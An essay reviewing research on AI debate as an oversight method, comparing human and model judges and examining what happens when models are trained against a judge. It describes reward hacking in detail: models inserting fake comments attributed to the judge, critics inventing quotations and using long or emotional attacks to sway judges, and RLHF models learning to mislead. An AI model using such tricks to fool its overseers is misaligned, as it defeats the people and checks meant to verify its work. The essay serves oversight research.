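We also need to know how often two people agree after the same debate. If they agree only 68% of the time, GPT-4o is as good a substitute for a person as another person would be. If they agree 90% of the time, GPT-4o is a poor substitute. Studies of model judges should routinely report this figure, because an agreement rate is hard to interpret without it.

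Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from the models' lead. The 51 people who judged debates had already taken part in the consultancy sessions, and the researchers had picked them for thoughtful engagement and well-explained reasoning, so ordinary participants might have done worse. Only model judges assessed the climate claims, so the comparison with people is limited to COVID-19, a subject nearly everyone had heard a lot of argument about before the experiment.

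### The mistakes a stand-in would have to share

A model judge with better judgement than people is a worse stand-in for them, even though better judgement is welcome in an overseer. If people would fall for an argument that the model judge rejects, the experiment makes the protocol look safer than it would be with people.

*Confirmation bias* documents a human mistake of this kind. The researchers gave 106 freelancers questions on surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, knew that such answers were usually right, and spent about 20 minutes per question checking online. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they checked, even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right.

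Judging by their written explanations, this may be because many participants took a failure to find a contradiction as a sign that the answer was right. One reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". That is weak evidence when the searcher doesn't know surgery, because they may not recognise a contradiction when they see one. Participants were right about 74% of the time, and would have scored 75% by accepting every answer. Half of them also had a list of research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer, but the list made no overall difference. For the wrong answers, experts thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

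Confirmation bias has little chance to affect the judge in most debate experiments, because the judge isn't told which answer the strong model would have chosen. A real overseer would often know or could guess, so even experiments with human judges may make debate look better than it would be in practice. The paper adds that researchers should consider confirmation bias in model judges too, and cites work that has found it in them. But a model and a person can both have this bias and still get different questions wrong.

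People sometimes know things that a model doesn't, and a stand-in for them can miss that as well. The same researchers reanalysed the chats from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching trial. On the exam questions, participants who ended up right had sent fewer messages on average (4.5 against 5.6), and accuracy was highest when they sent none. The researchers suggest that people answered what they already knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Harder questions could also have led to longer chats, so the pattern doesn't prove this explanation. If the explanation is right, though, part of the benefit came from facts that people knew and the model didn't. A small model trained on much the same text as the large one would bring fewer such facts, so an experiment that used it in place of people would understate what they added. People's advantage should also shrink as models learn more, so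 the 2022 result may overstate what people would add today.

AISI's *Cognitive Science*, an agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists further ways in which human supervisors go wrong, including limited attention. Someone auditing a long stream of harmless actions by an AI system, with a rare dangerous one among them, will find it hard to stay alert. A model doesn't tire in this way, and prompting it to act like a tired reviewer probably wouldn't reproduce the pattern of a real reviewer's lapses.

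The experiments with people also provide little evidence about fatigue. Carro and colleagues' participants each judged a single debate, with speeches kept short to hold their attention. The results cover 507 of the roughly 690 people who signed up, leaving out those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. These choices are sensible for a study of argument, but we can learn little from the results about how accurate an overseer would be after hours of judging AI work.

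People also judge experts by how they sound, and AISI suggests that non-experts can get real information from tone, confidence and crispness. It asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. A debater could presumably learn to fake them for a human audience. A model judge might ignore crisp style but give too much weight to length or a citation. If so, an experiment that used it in place of people would miss the risk from faked signals and find a risk that people don't face.

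### Confidence that means different things

A laboratory could use only the verdicts a judge is confident in. This worked fairly well with human judges in Carro and colleagues' debates. Verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all the verdicts in that analysis, but only 28% of the verdicts were that confident.

Consultancy had a worse effect, raising people's average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate. Confidence is thus misleading after consultancy, though it is a useful signal after another protocol. A model judge standing in for people would have to reproduce this difference.

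The models didn't respond as people did. Commercial models prompted to hold a belief became less confident after debates, even where their accuracy improved. Panels of Claude judges told to hold a false belief were more confident when wrong than when right, because their confidence followed the assigned belief. Gemma stayed above 93% confident in every condition, including those where it was usually wrong. If an experimenter discarded such a judge's low-confidence verdicts, the rest might be less accurate than the full set, and the experimenter would wrongly expect the same result with people.

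Human and model judges also differed when their verdicts were combined. When Carro and colleagues grouped human verdicts on the same debate in threes and took the majority, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Panels of three Claude judges with prompted beliefs went from 50.5% to 53.8%, which was not significant, and panels of seven did little better. Copies of a model largely repeat each other's mistakes, whereas different people bring different knowledge to a question, so a panel of copies is a poor substitute for a human jury even if each copy imitates a single juror fairly well.

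### Training a judge on human verdicts

One remedy is the predictor that Irving and colleagues proposed, a model fine-tuned on people's verdicts on many debates. Fine-tuning should be able to fix simple habits. If people have no strong preference for the first speaker, a judge trained on their verdicts can learn not to have one. It could also learn how far to trust a consultant. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, by Julian Michael, describes a judge calibrated for the same purpose, but calibration matches a judge's confidence to how often it is right. Training on human verdicts would lower the judge's trust in a consultant only as far as people's own, and would preserve any mistakes that people make.

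Even a good predictor can misrepresent people if it always gives the most likely verdict. Suppose that in each of 100 debates, 70% of people would choose the right answer. A judge that has learned this and always gives the majority verdict will be right all 100 times, while a typical person would be right about 70 times. To represent a randomly chosen person, the judge would have to choose the right answer with 70% probability in each debate. It could represent a particular person only if it also knew which mistakes that person makes, and it can't learn that from a few verdicts each from hundreds of strangers.

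The training data covers only the debaters and subjects that people have seen. A new debater might use a kind of argument that none of the recorded debates contain, and the predictor would then have to guess how people would react. The predictor might also overestimate what people know. After enough examples about supersonic aircraft, it may learn that many people don't know when Concorde flew. On a new subject, it has no way to be sure which facts people don't know, and may predict their reactions as if they had the information it has. Training a debater to win the predictor's approval would also encourage arguments on which the predictor and people differ.

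Fine-tuning a model judge on human verdicts can make an experiment more faithful to how people judge, but it doesn't make people better judges. If people can't tell which side of a debate is right, a perfect imitation of them can't either, so researchers would still have to find out whether people can judge the arguments correctly. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues that the cognitive and social sciences have a major part to play in making AI systems behave as people prefer. One obvious contribution would be experiments on how people judge AI arguments. A model judge can't replace these experiments, because they provide the human verdicts it is compared with.

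A model that will be the actual overseer should be as accurate as possible, without copying human mistakes. Its resemblance to people matters only where people's preferences are the standard. A practical reason for using a model as the overseer, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far too much for a person to judge quickly.

Where the model does stand in for a person, the test should give both the same transcripts, on subjects and from debaters left out of the training data. It should compare individual verdicts as well as averages, since two judges can each be right on seven claims out of ten and agree on only four. A model used to choose between protocols must also respond to a change of protocol as people do, and Carro and colleagues' results give little reason to assume that it will. An experimenter using GPT-5.2 as the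 judge would have concluded that debate helps, while one using Gemma would have concluded that it does harm. Only the human verdicts could show which model's response was closer to people's on these questions.

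## What happens when the stronger model is trained against the judge?

Most debate experiments use debaters that were not trained to persuade the judge. The experimenter prompts them, collects their arguments and counts how often the judge is right. A developer who used the same judge to train a model would reward it many thousands of times for whatever the judge approved. This would strengthen every habit that wins approval, including habits that exploit the judge's errors. Winning approval by exploiting those errors, instead of by being right, is judge hacking. Many papers call it reward hacking, a broader term for collecting reward without doing the intended task.

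An invented example shows why a one-off test can miss the problem. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 10% of ordinary faulty solutions, but 90% of those that end with a confident note saying that every step has been checked. If a model that hasn't been trained against the judge adds such a note 2% of the time, the judge approves 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90%, or about 12%, of its faulty solutions, which is only slightly more than if it never added the note. But training rewards the note, because the judge approves faulty solutions nine times as often when they include it. Once the model adds the note every time, the same judge approves 90% of its faulty solutions.

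Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found something similar with ordinary chat replies. They trained small judges to reproduce a stronger model's scores, then trained chat models to score well with the small judges. A judge's agreement with the stronger model on a fixed test set poorly predicted how well it held up in training. When the judges scored replies without reasoning first, the chat models earned nearly perfect marks from them while the stronger model's marks fell. Larger judges only delayed this. When the judges reasoned first, the chat models learned to fool both the judges and the stronger model, whose high marks made these judges seem much better.

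Training also changes how success is measured. In a post about their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues explain that a developer would keep only the trained model's first answer and discard the critic and the rest of the debate. The main result is therefore the accuracy of that answer, which can rise while the judge's verdicts get worse.

### Early attempts with hidden stories

At Anthropic in 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about stories the judge could not see, and trained the judge on the correct answers at the same time. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But any given judge was not clearly more accurate when the debaters were more skilful, so most of the improvement probably came from training the judge.

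*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* kept the judge fixed while training the debaters. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points, but training a consultant brought no such gain. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before training, while 98% of what the trained consultants quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

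The researchers also showed the speeches to a different model judge. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with the new one (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation was much weaker for consultants (0.51), apparently because they had learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

In both experiments the debaters had to defend assigned answers, half of them wrong. The results therefore can't show whether debate trains a model to give better answers.

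### A mathematics model and a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study of competition-style mathematics. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model against a frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not learn during the training. The judge was at first no weaker than the model at these problems, so the gap in ability opened only as the model trained.

One model learned to play both proposer and critic. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If the judge voted for the proposer six times, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model without a critic and, separately, with rewards taken from the answer key.

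To detect hacking, they compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge approved, and TN the number of incorrect ones it rejected. FP is the number of incorrect solutions it approved, and FN the number of correct ones it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

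Accuracy can make the damage look much smaller than MCC does. Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions are right, and the judge approves 630 of those and 100 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 83% and its MCC is 0.58. If it later approves 690 right solutions and 270 wrong ones, its accuracy falls to 72% and its MCC falls to 0.20.

Kenton and colleagues treat a fall in the judge's MCC as a sign of reward hacking. The MCC could also fall because a model that improves may be left with only the mistakes that are hardest to spot, but that doesn't explain why, without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked and then declined while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the reward rose less, the judge's MCC held up for much longer, and the model's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

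| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 77.30% |

The share of the performance gap recovered is

(0.7474 − 0.7263) ÷ (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 ÷ 0.0467

or about 45%. The gain behind that percentage is only 2.1 points, and the ceiling comes from a single training run. If another run had put the ceiling one point higher, the share would have been 37%, and one point lower would have made it 57%. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really the higher of the two, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

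They consider it more important that the accuracy lasted. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so can't know when to stop training. Comparing peak accuracies therefore favors the method without a critic, because it assumes that training stops at exactly the right moment.

Some of that lasting accuracy may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. A run without a critic at the same reduced learning rate would show how much of the delay in hacking came from the lower rate.

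### What the model learned to write

Without a critic, the model learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A test on the untrained model would presumably have contained few or no such comments, so it could not have measured how the judge would react to them.

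With a critic, the proposer did not pick up these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped and to quibble about the wording of the problem. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because it was rewarded when the judge rejected a solution, even though it was instructed to confirm correct ones.

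Rewards also overrode an instruction to be dishonest. When Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as without the instruction. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a mistake. This is a reason for caution about one-off experiments in which a model is told to lie, because a trained model's behaviour depends on what the judge has rewarded, and the instruction may soon have little influence.

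Other remedies did worse than training with no critic. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the model learned to hack the judge faster. When the model had to write its solution in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then dropped more sharply.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

The researchers then repeated the training with a weakened judge, which had no private reasoning and could give only a very short reply. Without a critic, the model hacked this judge sooner than it had hacked the normal one. A critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and a rebuttal by the proposer slowed it further. With both, the model was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critic. The rebuttal did not help with the normal judge.

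Elasky and colleagues warned that later speeches might be useful in training even though they made little difference in debates without training. This result supports the warning, at least for a weak judge, so one-off tests can also miss a benefit.

With the rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's did with only a critic, but fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. A one-off test measures only the starting level, so it could rank two protocols in the wrong order. For example, it would rank a protocol whose MCC soon drops from 0.6 to 0.2 above one whose MCC stays at 0.5.

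The debates were less encouraging than the scores. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations and falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. The proposer's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. Even so, when there was a rebuttal, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and the proposer's first answers were better.

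### Why the critic needed a word limit

The successful runs depended on a limit on critique length. In preliminary tests without one, the critic made much longer speeches and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer criticism. The model's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and deducted reward for any excess. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restricts the players.

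The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before responding, whereas the proposer has to write something that will survive any attack. Kenton and colleagues accept some of this imbalance. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues a case regardless of guilt, and only the proposer's first answer has to be right. But a 150-word limit could also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

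The researchers could see accuracy collapse in this experiment because they had an answer key, and they could adjust the rules until the collapse stopped. With research plans, which have no answer key, they would see only that the critic usually won. That might mean the critic was hacking the judge or that most of the plans were bad.

Another experiment suggests that the judge can be the bottleneck even when the critic is trained with the answer key. The researchers froze the proposer and trained the critic under two different rewards. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for giving the correct verdict itself, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the critic's arguments too rarely changed them.

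### When the critic defeats the judge

The project that trained debaters on the public MATH dataset got a more troubling result from a very similar game. With the small Llama 3.1 8B judge, the proposer's answers became more accurate throughout training. But in the version with a rebuttal and a closing speech by the critic, its verdicts became much less accurate after about the first 50 steps, because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

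The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language with little substance, and this tone swayed the judge. In its opening speech, the critic would agree that the solution was correct, then attack it in its closing speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The proposer kept improving even while the judge was rejecting its correct work, because training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge approves 10% of the correct attempts and 2% of the wrong ones, correct attempts still receive more reward on average, and the model learns to produce more of them. Arcadia Alignment make the same point, that a judge need only be informative on average for a model to learn from it. But if approvals became rare enough, most groups of attempts would contain none, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

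The stronger judge, Qwen3-30B, was almost perfect before training. It also came to reject more correct solutions, though more gradually and to a lesser extent. Scoring it only once would not have revealed this. The researchers ran each setting once and put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts, so they regard the gain in accuracy as an early sign that debate training can work.

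Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to saturation, since the untrained model had little left to learn on the MATH problems. In their own study, they used harder problems and more capable models, and trained all of the model's parameters.

These reasons are plausible, but the word limit is probably just as important. The critics in the MATH project could write several hundred words at a time. Kenton and colleagues' critic also defeated its judge when it had no word limit, even with the harder problems and the more capable models. In both studies, an unrestricted critic learned to win by overwhelming the judge, so the studies agree more than their headline results suggest.

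The judge's errors also went in opposite directions, because a proposer with no opponent learns to get wrong answers approved, while a dominant critic learns to get right answers rejected. An experimenter who counted only wrong approvals would think the critic had made the judge safer.

### Selecting arguments instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment imitated their effect by selection. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged them. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew n solutions at random and kept the one the judge liked best. If N solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N), the chance of keeping the one at rank r is

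(r ÷ N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

If the model is equally likely to produce each of 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when the judge picks from one sample (n = 1) and an 18% chance when it picks from ten (n = 10). A larger n therefore acts like more training against the judge.

On programming problems with no critic, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered the proposer's accuracy, which is judge hacking without any training. Adding a critic removed the effect. On ARC-AGI puzzles, selection alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a rebuttal helped further on the programs and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Giving the proposer more room to think, to match the extra text of a debate, did not explain the gains on programs and puzzles.

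An ordinary prompted critic worked about as well as one chosen for its success with the judge. But in preliminary training runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to be trained alongside the proposer.

Different amounts of optimization pressure may explain the disagreement. Over a long training run, a fixed critic in effect becomes part of the judge, and the proposer can learn which mistakes the two together miss. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions may apply far too little pressure for that. Arcadia Alignment say that a stronger critic might become useful only once the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary one.

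Selection can't fully replace training, because it can only find answers the model already writes and it treats each question separately. In training, a trick that works on one question can spread to all of them. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from a judge carried over from training problems to new ones better than rewards from the answer key did. They suggest that a judge's weak spots are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. Arcadia Alignment's judge also had to answer with a single word, and the main results cover only 28 questions.

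One of their examples shows how a selected critique can win for a bad reason. A program was supposed to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a small network. For three points in a line, starting in the middle, its formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6, and the judge still put the solution's chance of being right at 59%. A stronger critique gave 4 and rejected the formula as wrong, which reduced the judge's estimate to zero.

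The right number is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails, but its own calculation was also wrong. Arcadia Alignment present the critique as a successful counterexample. Selection favoured it because the judge accepted it, and the judge would presumably also have accepted a similar miscalculation used against a correct program.

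### Training the judge as well

If the stronger model will learn to exploit a fixed judge's weaknesses, one remedy is to keep training the judge. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* argues for this with an updated version of the 2018 pixel game. The judge is a small classifier that sees 4 of the 36 squares in an image. A strong agent names what the image shows and reveals squares to support its answer. In consultancy the agent picks all four squares, and in debate an opponent picks two of them.

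The judge first learned from randomly chosen squares, much as the original judge in the 2018 trial had learned from random pixels, according to OpenAI's account. So it had never seen evidence selected by someone trying to win. The table shows how often the agent's answer was right when the agent and its opponent both searched for the most effective squares. The random column gives the answer the judge would favour on average over all possible sets of four squares.

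| Images | Random squares | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits altered to hide simple clues | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| Small photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |

Consultancy got worse as the consultant became more skilled at finding squares that misled the judge. Debate mostly avoided this decline, but even at its best it was barely better than random squares. The opponent seems to have protected the judge from manipulation but added little insight.

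In other runs, the judge trained on the squares the agents chose. On the small photographs, debate's lead over consultancy then shrank from about 7 points to 1 (46.0% against 44.9%). Those runs used a larger classifier and a narrower search, so the judge's training may not explain the whole change. The post concludes that experimenters should train the judge, because the theory of debate assumes a judge limited only by its computing power. If debate beats consultancy only when the judge is untrained, it has worked for a different reason than the one the theory gives.

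This is a good argument about testing the theory, but a developer might care more about the protection. Real overseers, human or model, have flaws that training will never entirely remove, and a protocol that makes those flaws harder to exploit is useful whatever the mechanism. Images are also a favorable case for random evidence, because four random squares often give an accurate hint of what a picture shows, whereas four random lines from a novel would rarely answer a question about its plot.

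Training the judge can fail too. In one version, the judge learned to say whether the agent's answer was correct instead of classifying the image. The judge's training error fell steadily, but in 10 of 13 runs the agent's accuracy ended at about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. An experimenter who watched only the judge's error would have thought the training was working.

Somebody must supply correct answers for the judge to learn from, which is easy with images but hard with the work people most want to oversee. A panel of different judges may be a partial alternative, since a trick that fools one may not fool the others. Carro and colleagues mention diverse juries as a possible defence against systematic errors, but still describe preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

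### A judge that could not have known

An experiment can also make training against a judge look worse than it is. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that ordinary RLHF made models better at convincing people without making their answers more accurate. Some of its experiments used the QuALITY stories. In 2026, ICLR Blogposts, a series attached to a machine-learning conference, published a re-analysis by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, titled *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

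They found that the reward model, which acted as the judge in training, saw the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. It could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the story. The software also cut the story off so early that, in 86% to 88% of the examples, the model being trained didn't see the information needed to answer. When they repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

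That is a sensible thing for a model to learn when it can't find the answer and nobody can tell whether it has. The result is weak evidence about whether RLHF makes models misleading when the truth is available to them. When the researchers supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model that could fit them in its context window, and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original set-up, accuracy went from about 52% to 50%.

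According to the original study's lead author, human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments had not seen the whole story either. But they had quotations that software had checked against the text and, in debates, an opponent's reply. A judge with neither can rely only on the argument's tone and internal logic.

The re-analysis repeated only one of the original training settings and none of the tests with people. When the researchers withheld the missing information again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn, but the newer model or its reasoning may explain why the hacking disappeared. The researchers accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly the original experiment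 supports that claim.

Before training a model against a weak judge, experimenters should check that the judge can tell some right answers from wrong ones and that the model has enough information to find the right answers. Kenton and colleagues' design covers both. Training on the answer key showed that the model could improve, and the MCC shows whether the judge's verdicts carry any information. Their weakened judge is a less certain case because it had so little room to reason. It accepted quotations that the critic had invented, even though it had the real solution, and a person with time to compare the two might have noticed.
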